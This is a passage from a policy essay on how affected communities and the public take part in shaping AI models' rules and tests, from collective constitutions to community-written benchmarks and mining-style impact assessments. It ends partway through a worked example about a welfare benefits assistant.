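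To test the criteria, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, to rank fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three-quarters of comparisons. They therefore predict a crowd's average opinion fairly well but individual preferences poorly.

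One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Participants suggested that a good answer should point out patriarchal power and possible drawbacks for women. The short version reduced this to mentioning "how polygyny affects gender equality", but kept a suggestion to use simple analogies. OpenAI recruited people by country and ability to read English, not by experience of such marriages, so there is no reason to think that any Senegalese woman in a polygynous marriage helped write the standard.

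The full version at least keeps what the short one leaves out, and anyone can compare the two. This is an advantage over ordinary preference data, which records which answer people preferred but not why. But participants could not see each other's criteria, so nobody could be persuaded by a good one. Hitzig and colleagues offer the criteria mainly as a research tool and do not report changing a model because of them.

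OpenAI has continued to endorse the general idea of public input. The company says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment "to help keep humanity in control". In a 2026 study of training models to have beneficial traits, OpenAI researchers wrote that deciding which values AI should have requires "societal deliberation and collective input". Neither statement commits the company to following the results of that input.

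### Talking to groups, and recording who disagrees

Google DeepMind's STELA study (2024) came closer to consulting affected communities. Bergman and colleagues held discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States about how a language model should answer. Participants could hear each other's reasons and explain what an answer meant to someone in their position, which a ranking does not capture. But the groups were still very broad, and people who share an ethnicity or gender do not necessarily suffer the same harm from a particular system. STELA also studied how to learn what people want but gave the groups no authority over a model, so it does no better than a survey on the test for tokenism.

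The PRISM dataset (2024), by Kirk and colleagues, covers far more people. It links the backgrounds and stated preferences of 1,500 participants from 75 countries to their ratings in 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. A developer can use these links to check whether an answer that is popular overall is unpopular with, say, older women. The dataset includes samples designed to represent the British and American populations. Participants chose what to talk about, so they could raise subjects that a developer might not have thought of. But they have no say in whether or how a developer uses the dataset.

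### Inside the companies

The people who run these exercises often want them to achieve more than they do. For *Going Public* (2023), Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 industry practitioners and experts about public participation in commercial AI labs. The interviewees saw participation as a way to make AI benefit society, but described it as expensive and scattered across separate teams. They also worried about exploiting participants, and found it hard to know whom to ask about a system with no definite use. Companies had little incentive to disclose what they had tried. Groves and colleagues concluded that participants had no decision-making power and that the work had little lasting effect on the labs.

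Twelve interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and they took place before Anthropic and OpenAI published their main exercises. But the account resembles what practitioners told Bainton and Kung about mining, where a general manager usually controls the budget. Even a researcher who recruits a thousand people usually cannot promise them that the product team will listen.

Projects outside the big companies vary more. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 AI projects that had a documented way for affected people or frontline workers to influence decisions. Many were led by universities and non-profit organisations. It cites an earlier review by Delgado and colleagues, which also found large differences in how much agency projects gave people. Across the 131 projects, people most often took part in defining the problem (85 projects), governance (72) and evaluation (57).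 Only 16 projects involved them in training a model and nine in developing one.

These counts are incomplete. Mushkani searched mainly English- and German-language sources, and half the projects were in North America or Europe. A company that consulted people privately would not appear. Even so, he included only projects that documented a way for participants to have influence, and few of them let participants influence a model's training, as Collective Constitutional AI did.

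Low public participation in training is not necessarily a bad sign, because a tenants' group, for example, may care much more about whether a landlord is allowed to use a model at all than about how an engineer adjusts it. But people who take no part in training a general-purpose model depend on others to represent their views in it.

### A sample of the public, or the people affected?

Anthropic and OpenAI asked samples of the public, which can be the better choice for some questions. A rule about political balance or tone, for example, concerns most people about equally, since nearly everyone may use a chatbot or live with its effects. A well-drawn sample also makes it harder for a company to pick friendly participants, or for a small organised group to present its opinions as the public's. It avoids disputes over who may speak for a community, like the one at Canatuan.

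Anthropic's sample produced the accessibility principle that the company's own constitution lacked, even though disabled people were not specially recruited. This suggests that a majority will not always neglect a minority. But the other participants gave up almost nothing by supporting the principle, and it was only a general call for the model to be accessible. A blind user could have explained which answers her screen reader garbles.

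Asking affected people is better than asking the general public when a rule can seriously harm a few, as happened with the benefits assistant, because those affected bear the harm and know how it comes about. A developer that ranks harms by severity would have to look for such people, however few they are. It could start with those who have complained, or with the charities and legal advice centres that deal with the consequences.

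Affected communities are harder to find and represent fairly than the general public. A developer may call a few advocates "the community" and treat their attendance as consent.

A developer can combine the two approaches. If one adult in 200 has no fixed address, it would need a random sample of about 20,000 to hear from 100 of them. It could instead recruit 100 through shelters and advice centres, survey them alongside the usual random sample of 1,000, and report their answers separately. An overall average could hide the fact that people in the larger sample like a rule that the 100 say would cut off their income.

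A representative sample of 1,002 Americans cannot keep pressing an AI developer to honour its promises, because the participants do not know each other and none of them has the job of checking what the developer does after the survey ends. Residents at Panguna had lawyers and landowner associations that were still pressing Rio Tinto years after the first complaint. A tenants' union or a disability organisation could do the same with an AI developer.

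## Can affected communities write the tests that AI systems must pass?

In participatory evaluation, affected people help decide what to measure, how to score it or what counts as a pass. The resulting test can stay in use longer than a public survey, because anyone with access to a new model can ask it the same questions and compare the results. Participatory evaluation could therefore keep some pressure on a developer after the meetings end.

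In experiments published in 2026, blind people, schoolchildren, disability organisations and members of the public helped write tests for AI systems. They noticed things that researchers and AI models had missed. But most joined after someone else had chosen the subject, and no developer's system had to pass the tests.

### From a concern to a score

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) illustrates the early steps with a publicly owned railway that wants AI to rank job applicants. Someone there asks whether employees are relying on the tool too much and losing their skills. That concern has to be defined before anyone can test it. Over-reliance might mean, for example, that recruiters accept the tool's ranking without reading the applications.

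The evaluators would then write a rubric, with criteria such as whether the recruiter noticed a qualified person near the bottom of the list. They would choose test cases, perhaps 50 batches of applications, some deliberately misranked. After scoring what the recruiters did, they would need a pass mark, such as catching nine misrankings in ten.

If every applicant in the test cases has had an unbroken career, the score won't show how the system treats a woman who took five years off to care for her mother. If the pass mark is low, a system can pass with an alarming score. Holmes and colleagues want people who stand to gain or lose from the criteria to help inform those criteria, but they have not tried the method on a real railway.

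Residents near a mine often meet the consultants only after the company has settled the terms of reference. Similarly, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* that participants in AI testing typically join at the end, to judge a model's outputs.

### Arguing with the categories

*When Youth Enter The Chat* (Santos-Deonizio, Malamut and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that used GPT-5.1 to sort sentences from maths lessons into categories such as "off-task" and "claim". Four eighth-graders on the West Coast of the United States joined the project late, after the researchers had taken the categories from education research. By then, six adults, all current or former teachers and educators, had also labelled about 41,000 utterances so that the team could check the model's labels.

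The students then reviewed the model's labels for their own conversations and agreed with most. But one student, Ximena, objected when the model marked "Math pisses me off" as off-task. She said she had been talking about maths, "but not in a good way". Another student, Diego, had told his partner that he felt the answer was 28 "for some reason", which the model labelled as both a claim and a disagreement. Diego said he was only guessing and asked, "There's no guess?"

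The researchers had no category for guesses, so a more accurate model would not have helped Diego. They measured accuracy by how well the model reproduced the adults' labels, and even a model that matched those labels perfectly would not have labeled anything as a guess.

Students are not always the best judges of their own talk. Ximena had an obvious reason to deny being off-task, and a teacher might want to know when frustration is getting in the way of work. Four students from one classroom are also too few to show how common such disagreements are. But the measure did lack a category it needed, and the adults who designed it had not noticed.

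### Writing the rubric

Johnson and colleagues involved people earlier, asking them what a good result would look like. They held hour-long online workshops with 27 people: ten blind or partially sighted people in the UK, nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. Members of the research team who belonged to these communities had already picked two objects for each community. The objects included the guide cane, the braille notetaker (an electronic device for reading and writing braille) and the Chundan Vallam, a long "snake boat" that Keralans race at festivals.

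Participants reviewed AI-generated images and real photographs, with spoken descriptions for those who needed them. They said which pictures were fit to show the public and what an appropriate picture had to include. The researchers turned these answers into lists of yes-or-no criteria. A guide cane, for instance, needed a tip at the bottom and could not look like a wooden walking stick. An image passed only if it met every criterion.

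Some of the criteria were based on preference as well as fact. Braille notetakers can have a conventional keyboard or a braille one. Blind participants wanted pictures to show the braille keyboard, a choice that technical knowledge alone could not have settled. They thought the braille keyboard better reflected a culture based on touch, and it suited their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

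The researchers also asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write rubrics for the same objects. Its rubric for the notetaker required a display for visual feedback, which is no use to a blind person. But its criteria for the Kasavu saree, a white and gold garment from Kerala, largely matched the community's. Johnson and colleagues suggest that community members could check a model's draft first, and that researchers could hold longer workshops only for subjects the model gets wrong.

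Participants did not control the final rubrics. The researchers left out criteria that people disagreed about, such as whether a cane could have red reflective tape, and they acknowledge that this risks repeating dominant views. They recruited participants through their own networks and met them once. They paid them £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India.

### Choosing the questions

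Samiksha, a project in India, asked people to write the test questions. The Collective Intelligence Project ran it with Microsoft Research India and Karya, an organisation that pays people in India to produce data for AI. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat et al., 2025) describes the pilot. The researchers interviewed five health organisations about what patients ask, then paid 15 speakers of Hindi, Kannada or Malayalam to write 810 questions. One person had heard from a friend that women who often wear jeans at night are less likely to have children and asked whether this was true, a question that a medical exam would be unlikely to include.

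In *Samiksha*, Bhat, Hamna and colleagues expanded the test to more than 23,000 questions in 11 languages, covering health, law, education and finance. Some models answered questions in Bengali as if the person lived in Bangladesh, recommending payment apps used there instead of Indian ones. The mistake was understandable, since people speak Bengali in both countries and the questions did not specify one, but it would leave someone in Kolkata with useless advice.

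The question writers did not represent everyone these systems affect. In the pilot they were between 19 and 36, all but one had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly. The health organisations could speak about poorer and rural patients, but nobody paid them for their time. The researchers' examples also influenced what people wrote. One about a snakebite prompted several questions about rat bites. Starting from an AI-written rubric might influence people in the same way.

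Other organisations can write tests without running a project of this size. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Why You Should Care About AI Evaluations* describes Weval, a free platform where people such as doctors and teachers can test AI for their own work. Weval's tests already cover mental health safety and legal reasoning in particular regions, according to the Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals*. A tenants' union could use such a platform to check what chatbots tell people about eviction, if it had someone with time to write and maintain the test.

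In public red-teaming, volunteers try whatever they think might make a model fail, without a fixed list of questions. At the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried this on language models from eight companies. The method can uncover failures nobody had thought to test for, but it is a poor way to measure how often they happen. If determined volunteers get 40 harmful answers in a weekend, ordinary users might still see one every day or almost never. To find out which, someone would have to turn the discovery into a set of realistic questions.

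Open invitations also tend to attract people who enjoy breaking software. A claimant who lost her income because of a chatbot's mistake is unlikely to attend a hacker conference, although she could suggest better questions than most attendees.

### One representative's ratings

Scoring is the most laborious part of a test, because people have to repeat it for every new model. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports an attempt to train a model to score images as a particular community would. The researchers worked with three organisations, representing blind people in Kenya, people of short stature in Kenya and little people in the United States.

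Each organisation had already assembled about 400 photographs showing how its members wanted the world to see them. For blind people in Kenya, these included pictures of students and of adults with careers, to counter the belief that schooling is wasted on blind children. The researchers used descriptions of these photographs to generate new images with three AI models. A representative of each organisation rated the images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good), and the researchers trained a separate "Community Scorer" on each representative's ratings.

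They then tested the scorers on new images using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the scorer and the representative put the images in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The scorers reached 0.22 for blind people in Kenya, 0.35 for people of short stature in Kenya and 0.50 for little people in the United States. If there were no ties, a scorer with a tau of 0.22 would order about 61 of every 100 pairs of images the same way as the representative, and one with 0.50 would order 75 the same way. The same AI model without the extra training scored about zero for all three groups. The best existing measure did somewhat worse than the scorers, but with so few images the difference could be due to chance.

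The researchers also simulated a filter that blocks poor images before users see them. The untrained model let through at least 95 per cent of the images the representatives had rated badly, while the Community Scorers let through 20 to 50 per cent. The Community Scorers also blocked 10 to 31 per cent of the good images.

Relying on one representative is partly justified, since each had worked with members to agree on what good representation meant. But the ratings do not record any remaining disagreement among members. Representatives can also be inconsistent. When the representative of the Kenyan blind organisation rated some images again, the two sets of ratings agreed only moderately (0.54, where 1 is perfect).

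The researchers removed images with deformed bodies before the representatives saw them. They worried that looking at a model's worst outputs could be distressing, as it can be for red-teamers. This was considerate, but it means nobody has established whether the scorers can recognise the most offensive images.

### How good is an automated judge?

Evaluators often give a rubric to a language model and have it score the outputs, instead of training a scorer on people's ratings. Suppose a community panel and an automated judge of this kind each score the same 100 chatbot answers:

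| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel passes | 73 | 7 | 80 |
| Panel fails | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 86 answers, which sounds impressive. But a judge that passed everything would agree with the panel on 80. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for agreement by chance. If the panel and the judge each failed 20 per cent of answers at random, they would both pass 64 per cent (0.8 × 0.8) and both fail 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68 per cent. Kappa divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

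(0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.56

Whether 0.56 is good enough depends on how a developer uses the judge. The panel and the judge each fail 20 answers, so the judge gets the chatbot's overall failure rate right. A developer could rely on it to check that the rate is below 25 per cent. But if the developer uses the judge to stop bad answers from reaching people, seven of the 20 answers that the panel failed will get through.

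Suppose there are 10,000 answers. At two minutes each, the panel would need more than 330 hours, while the judge might finish in an afternoon. But at the same rates, the judge would pass 700 of the 2,000 answers that the panel would fail. The panel could spend about 13 hours checking a random 400 of the 8,000 answers the judge had passed. It would expect to find about 35 bad ones, enough to show that the judge was missing many, but about 665 others would remain undetected.

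That may be acceptable when testing whether a chatbot is polite, but it is much harder to accept when a bad answer can cost someone three months' income, as with the benefits assistant. The missed answers may also be concentrated in one group. If all seven went to people with no fixed address, the judge could be almost useless to them, yet its kappa would be the same.

Johnson and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, agreed with a researcher at almost the same rate on images of snake boats and guide canes, but it judged the canes reasonably well and the boats no better than chance. It agreed with the researcher on 83 per cent of the snake boat images, but the researcher had failed all 50, so every image the judge passed was a mistake, and kappa comes to zero. On guide canes they agreed on 84 per cent of images, but the researcher had passed 40 per cent of them, and kappa comes to about two-thirds.

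GPT-4o was good at recognising whether a cane was white, but bad at judging shapes and arrangements, such as the dots in a braille character. Newer models may well do better. A more basic limitation is that the researchers compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of one researcher, not with the workshop participants'. When a researcher applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the judgements matched those of most participants more than 80 per cent of the time. But the rubrics were based on those participants' comments on the same images, so a good match was likely.

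In the Indian pilot, Hamna and colleagues compared automated judges' scores with those of native speakers. The correlation was only about 0.13, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two automated judges correlated with each other at about 0.40, so a developer should not take agreement between AI judges as a sign that people would agree too. But the judges ranked the three tested models in roughly the same order as people did, which suggests that they can be more useful for comparing models than for checking individual answers.

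The larger Samiksha study casts doubt even on that use. Automated judges ranked GPT-5 first of 14 models, while native speakers who scored answers one at a time ranked it last. But when native speakers chose between pairs of answers, GPT-5 came second. Their scores for single answers ranged only from 2.43 to 2.68 on a scale from 1 to 3. The disagreement therefore came partly from how the researchers asked the question. Giving one of the automated judges examples of people's scores moved GPT-5 from first to sixth in that judge's ranking.

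### When a model replaces the people themselves

Some proposals go further and use a model to work out what people are concerned about. Holmes and colleagues say a language model could serve as a "lightweight elicitation tool" when people are hard to reach directly, but that learning what they know and haven't written down usually requires talking to them. *No Walkovers*, an article about human rights impact assessments from BIICL, a British institute of international law, is more cautious. It argues that AI tools should not decide whose concerns matter most, and that an AI summary is not a complete account of rights-holders' views.

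BIICL's caution is justified, because errors at this stage are harder to detect. If a judge applies criteria that a community wrote, the community can score some of the same answers and see where the judge goes wrong. But concerns that a model invents for the community can only be checked by asking the community, which is the work the model was supposed to save. A model can still help by searching records for problems to raise with people, as long as nobody treats its list as the community's answer.

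### Who sets the pass mark?

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) describes the only one of these experiments where participants set pass marks. The researchers asked 18 people without AI training to judge the fairness of a model that sorts borrowers into good and bad credit risks. The researchers chose the scenario, the model and the data (a widely used set of 1,000 German credit records). In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants explained what fairness meant to them, learned about existing measures and then built their own criteria with help from software and a researcher.

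The 18 participants produced 47 criteria. Experts often apply a single measure to legally protected characteristics such as gender and race. Participants used existing measures unchanged in 15 criteria, but 13 of these concerned other characteristics, such as having an unskilled job. One participant, who had previously been turned down as an immigrant, wanted to guard against bias based on nationality or race.

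Participants also decided how much unfairness to tolerate, and most set the limit between 0 and 20 per cent. The choice of limit can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model approves 70 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women. A common rule requires the lower rate to be at least 80 per cent of the higher one, and this model passes because 60 is about 86 per cent of 70. It would fail if the largest gap allowed were five percentage points.

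Some criteria might not have achieved what the participants wanted. Ten of the 47 banned the model from using certain information, such as gender or whether the person had a telephone. But a model that doesn't use a borrower's gender can still treat women worse if it uses information that correlates with gender, such as job or savings history. An expert could explain this and suggest also comparing approval rates for men and women. The participant would still decide how large a difference was acceptable.

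The study shows that people without technical training can set a pass mark. It does not show that a community can agree on one, because each participant worked alone and nobody had to reconcile the 18 sets of criteria. No real loan depended on the result, and five of the participants had never borrowed.

The projects left different decisions to the people who took part:

| Project | Settled before people arrived | What people contributed | Pass mark |
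|---|---|---|---|
| Student talk (Santos-Deonizio and colleagues) | Categories, adult labels and AI labels | Objections to labels and categories | None |
| Cultural objects (Johnson and colleagues) | Objects and sample images | Criteria for a good image | Researchers required every criterion |
| Community Scorers | Image models and rating scale | Photographs, themes and ratings | Researchers set the filter's threshold |
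| Credit ratings (Luo and colleagues) | Scenario, data and model | Definitions, measures and limits | Each participant chose |
| Samiksha (Bhat and colleagues) | Four subject areas and the overall method | Topics, questions, advice on rubrics and scores | None; the study ranked models |

### Has any developer acted on the results?

None of the four 2026 experiments reports that a developer changed a model or held back a release because of what participants said, which is not surprising for research studies. Johnson and colleagues warn that participants may see no improvement in the models people actually use. The Community Scorers changed which images got through a simulated filter, but not the models that made them. Microsoft researchers worked on both image studies and on Samiksha, so at least one large AI company had people who knew the results well.

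The Samiksha studies likewise rank models but do not report that any developer changed a model in response. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says that AI labs and governments have used the organisation's work to shape how AI systems behave. That claim covers all of its work and does not identify a particular model that changed. At DEF CON, volunteers could report a failure, but each company decided whether to fix it, and it is unclear which fixes the companies made.

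Writing rules has had slightly more success so far than writing tests, because Collective Constitutional AI led Anthropic to add one principle to the constitution of a released model. Developers pay attention to tests, but they can choose which ones. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA*, the company uses its own test of Indian languages and culture to track its models' progress. Experts wrote the questions, scoring criteria and ideal answers, then reviewed one another's work.

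### More accurate, or more legitimate?

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and legitimate if the people it concerns have good reason to accept how it was made. Participation can improve either validity or legitimacy without improving the other.

The evidence that participation improves validity is strongest where people know something that outsiders can't easily find out. Diego knew he was guessing, and blind participants knew how they wanted artists and advertisers to depict a notetaker. Participation helps less with technical facts. Scorers in the Indian pilot struggled to judge whether medical answers were accurate, so the larger study asked how far they would trust an answer instead. Those ratings are useful, but they don't establish accuracy, since people can trust a wrong answer.

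Health specialists who advised Samiksha noticed that if a chatbot suggests yoga or a home remedy alongside advice to see a doctor, someone afraid of a diagnosis may try the remedy first and delay treatment. Ordinary users might miss this danger, and a patient might well rate the answer as very helpful. A good health test would therefore need patients to write the questions and say whether they could follow the advice, and clinicians to judge whether it was safe.

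These studies do not show that community-written tests are better overall than expert-written ones. A fair comparison would run both on the same models and see which better predicted the problems people later had. Instead, researchers compared participants' views with AI-written rubrics, standard measures or an AI model's labels. The Community Scorers also had an advantage over existing measures, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same representative's opinions. That is reasonable if the aim is to reproduce those opinions, but it cannot show whether other community members share them.

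Legitimacy depends largely on who took part and on whose behalf. Johnson and colleagues' ten blind and partially sighted participants could speak from experience, but nobody had chosen them to speak for blind people in Britain, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The Kenyan organisations' representatives had a stronger claim to speak for their members because they had consulted them first. An organisation with a clear mandate could still write a bad test, for example by banning gender from a credit model without checking how many women the model approved.

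Removing disagreement from a test makes it simpler to run but somewhat less legitimate. The researchers could have kept red reflective tape in the guide cane rubric as a separate item that wasn't required for passing, and reported how many participants wanted it. A developer would then have known that blind people disagreed about the tape, instead of having no reason to think about it.

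## What would give communities a binding say over an AI developer?

A community has a binding say over a company when it can withhold something the company needs, or when a court, customer or government will do so on its behalf. People near a mine may own the land it needs, and they can block its road, challenge its permits or complain to its lenders. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that she can't claim a benefit, she usually has no such leverage over the company that trained the model. For most people affected by AI, a binding say would have to come from a law or from a contract with the developer's customers.

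### What could a community withhold?

In AI, the nearest equivalent to a community's land is data, because developers train their models on what members of the public have written. A mining company has to dig where the ore is, but a developer can do without any one person's writing and may already have used it. A media union that controls thousands of articles therefore has bargaining power that fifty scattered claimants lack.

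Workers have bargaining power because they can withhold their labour. Pandey and Saxena give the example of UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project that involved workers in designing technology. It produced a legal agreement backed by the authority of a trade union independent of the employers. Engineers and raters at AI companies could bargain in a similar way, though they would be doing so on behalf of people they don't know.

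Communities affected by AI have no close equivalent to blocking a mine's road. Users can boycott a chatbot, but applicants rejected by a landlord's chatbot were never its customers. People can obstruct a data centre, and organised opposition to new sites has led some authorities to strengthen public input and others to try to prevent local review altogether. A data centre's neighbours can put pressure on the company that builds it, but they have no particular reason to do so on behalf of benefit claimants in another city.

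A mine needs a licence, whereas in most countries a developer can release an AI model without one. Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make some organisations assess an AI system's effects on rights before using it, but they could comply without consulting anyone. Lawsuits can be expensive for a company, as Nevsun's was, but a claimant would first have to discover that a model was involved and then show that it caused their loss. Investors can also demand an assessment, but the steering committee for the one they obtained at Marlin had no seat for the affected communities.

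Procurement, or buying by public bodies, is probably the best substitute. A welfare office can refuse to buy an assistant unless the supplier accepts its conditions. Losing one small office's business won't worry a large developer, but losing a government that buys for every office in the country might. But the buyer holds this power, so it helps claimants only if the contract gives them rights that the office can't quietly drop.

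### A plan for sharing control

*A Collaborative Approach to Human Rights Impact Assessments* (Cordes, Szoke-Burke and colleagues, 2017) gives a detailed plan for joint assessments of mining and similar projects. It draws on interviews with 49 people who had experience of assessments or similar joint projects, and the Danish Institute for Human Rights helped to write it. Under this plan, the company and the affected people first sign an agreement on the rules. A steering committee with members from both sides then oversees the work, a trustee holds the money, and a team of residents, company staff and independent specialists carries out the study. Company staff stay out of interviews with residents, who can later withdraw what they said.

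Nobody had carried out such an assessment when the guidance appeared. Panguna's oversight committee later came close to it.

The guidance gives communities more control over the study than over what the company does afterward. It suggests that the company promise only its "best efforts" to carry out the recommendations, because a firmer promise might deter companies from taking part. Cordes and colleagues also think the method would be very hard to apply to a whole industry, since too many people would need representatives. A general-purpose model has the same problem, so the method is better suited to a particular use of AI, such as the benefits assistant, than to the model behind it.

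### Who pays, who writes the brief and who has a seat

Bainton and Kung's interviews could not show whether consultants would write franker reports if someone other than the company paid them. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution for the regulator, gives better evidence. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) studied 473 factories and put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund. Independent engineers rechecked a fifth of the readings, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

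Under the old system, an auditor's report was 29 percentage points more likely than a recheck to show that a factory met the limit. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 points. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest auditors. The factories also polluted less.

The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't prove that third-party funding works by itself. The fall in pollution also came at the high readings most likely to bring a costly penalty, which suggests that honest reports achieve little unless someone acts on them. Another limit is that an engineer can check a factory's waste water by measuring it again, whereas nobody can rerun an interview with a frightened villager. AI tests are more like the waste water measurements, because a second team can put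 the same questions to the same model.

The central fund paid 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, nearly twice the usual price. Much of the increase covered the cost of doing the job properly, since a thorough audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. For rights assessments, Cordes and colleagues would prefer money from foundations or other outsiders, though they doubt there is enough for every study. As a fallback, outsiders could pay for the scoping and the company could pay for the rest through the trustee. In the longer term, a government could charge companies a levy.

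When affected people help write a study's terms of reference, the study covers questions that are left out when the scope is set before they join. At Panguna, joint drafting led to a study of the dangers that worried residents most. This is only one case, however, and joint drafting takes time because residents may need legal advice and training first. Cordes and colleagues also want the agreed terms to state which outcomes are ruled out. People would then know if a developer had already decided to release its product whatever the study finds, and could decide whether to have their names associated with the study.

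Seats on the governing body are meant to stop the company from settling every disagreement itself, but they are easy to take away. At the Eagle Mine in Michigan, a local foundation passed the company's money to an environmental group that monitored the mine, and a board of community members approved the group's plans. A 2016 amendment to the agreement abolished the board, and the group then had to submit its plans to the company. Community members were not parties to the agreement, so they were badly placed to object.

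Communities may also hold most of the seats in a forum without gaining a say over how the company operates. At Newmont's Ahafo mine in Ghana, a forum set up by written agreement had three company representatives, 18 from community groups and 20 from the traditional chieftaincies. But it dealt with local development projects that the mine's revenue would pay for, rather than with how Newmont ran the mine.

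Shared control can end in deadlock, so the rules need to specify who breaks a tie. It helps to have a chair whom all sides trust. At the Tintaya mine in Peru, the community, the non-governmental organisations and the company each nominated three candidates to chair their talks, and they appointed the one person on all three lists.

### Seeing the system and publishing the findings

To test an assistant properly, people need to use a trial version before launch, read a sample of anonymised conversations in which it turned people away, and have a technical adviser who works for them. The evidence for this is indirect, because participants in the studies of community-written tests did not have early access to an unreleased product.

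Access takes staff time and risks leaks. Companies often handle the risk with non-disclosure agreements, which BSR's *Conducting Stakeholder Engagement* (2025), a guide for companies working on generative AI, describes as sometimes necessary but often a problem for campaigners. A broad agreement can stop a charity from discussing what it learned with colleagues or campaigning on similar issues, and some organisations refuse to sign any. A narrower agreement could cover the design of unreleased features until release day and exclude information about harm to claimants.

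Access is of limited use if the developer can withhold the results, as Meta did with its India assessment. Cordes and colleagues say that the company should never see the report before everyone else or be able to overrule others' edits, even if it paid for the assessment. Steering committee members may correct factual errors. At Marlin, a similar rule kept severe criticism of Goldcorp in the published report, but Goldcorp did not stop expanding. Publication can expose a company to lawsuits and endanger interviewees, so the report's writers would still have to remove names and identifying details.

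### Making the findings count

The people who spoke at Marlin had no right to a reply. Amnesty International's *Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2025), written for researchers who investigate governments, calls for authorities to at least give "robust and legitimate justifications" when they don't act on people's concerns. An AI developer could promise to answer each finding by a fixed date and to name the person responsible for any repair.

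A duty to explain refusals takes little effort to meet, but a company can meet it without changing anything. OpenAI explained why it refused to allow more tailored political content, but participants had no way to contest the explanation. A deadline has more force if missing it delays the release.

Letting communities delay a system would give them a stronger say. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls for paid community bodies whose authority over "evaluation priorities and deployment thresholds" for high-risk systems is guaranteed by contracts or regulations. There is no good evidence yet on how this would work for AI. At mines and gas plants, the clearest successes were those of the Squamish and Stk'emlupsemc te Secwepemc nations, whose legal claims made it risky to build without them.

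Benefit claimants can't simply rely on the Indigenous right to consent. According to Amnesty International, human rights bodies have applied that standard almost entirely to Indigenous peoples, with recent exceptions in specific circumstances. A short delay for a serious, demonstrated fault is easier to justify, because it postpones a decision without giving one group permanent control over it. Cordes and colleagues suggest a related agreement for mines, in which residents file no new complaints for perhaps six months and the company pauses development.

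Exceptions can make such a power useless. A 2021 Detroit ordinance requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police use new surveillance technology. But the police can use it without the usual approval in "exigent circumstances", and they decide what counts as exigent. Someone other than the organisation that wants to proceed should decide what counts as an emergency.

Some harm will appear only after release, however careful the testing. The remedy is a complaints process in which someone independent of the developer can order a correction and compensation. Panguna's residents had no such process, and they needed six years and a good deal of outside pressure to win a promise of money. A complaints body with these powers costs more to run than one without them, and it needs a fund for compensation.

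### How would a participation ledger work?

These promises are hard to enforce if nobody can tell which complaint led to which change, or whether a later update undid it. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes recording this in a "participation ledger", a shared log that software can read. Each contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, has an entry giving the person's role, what they agreed to and the terms of their payment. Engineers who change the system must cite the contributions behind the change and attach a test that anyone can repeat on later versions. Each entry also carries a code calculated from its contents that stops matching if someone rewrites the entry.

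In one worked example, people at a planning workshop notice that AI-generated pictures of a waterfront leave out continuous paths for wheelchairs. Engineers fix the problem, and the system passes a test scored with the participants' own rubric, but the next version fails it. A community representative issues a "capability voucher", which pauses the picture generator until engineers repair it and it passes the test. The people who contributed the test earn "participation credits", which the organisation running the tool can convert into pay.

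A voucher is binding only inside an organisation that has agreed to honour it. A city could switch off the picture generator in its own workshops but could not make the developer withdraw the model elsewhere. Mushkani proposes a contract clause that would require suppliers to deliver the ledger with every release. Under this clause, suppliers must report whether a voucher is in force, but a buyer would need to add a sentence requiring them to obey it.

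The ledger is still a design. Mushkani wrote a data format, checked that sample entries fitted it, and planned interviews with officials, community representatives and engineers. He also read the public documents of four urban planning projects, at least three of which he had worked on. None fully recorded how particular contributions led to particular changes, and only one set out its payment terms. Nobody has shown that filling these gaps in the records would give people more power.

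Pandey and Saxena think that more sophisticated records make the "legibility trap" worse by filtering out awkward comments more efficiently. A request for wheelchair paths is easy to turn into a test, but a demand that the city stop using AI pictures altogether leads to no repair or test, so it would probably earn no credits. A ledger would be fairer to people who make such demands if it kept their refusal in their own words and required a dated answer. It would also have to hide their identities, because someone could use a permanent record of who complained to punish them.

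### The benefits assistant, from scoping to release

Suppose the welfare office wants to replace the assistant that turned away people without a fixed address. Before inviting bids, it gives a trustee enough money to fund a panel of twelve. Eight members have tried to claim without the usual documents, and the office finds them through shelters, refuges and advice centres. The other four are two ordinary claimants, a benefits lawyer and a member of the office's staff. The panel members write the terms of reference together and agree that the panel may bar the assistant from handling certain claims but may not change who is entitled to the benefit.

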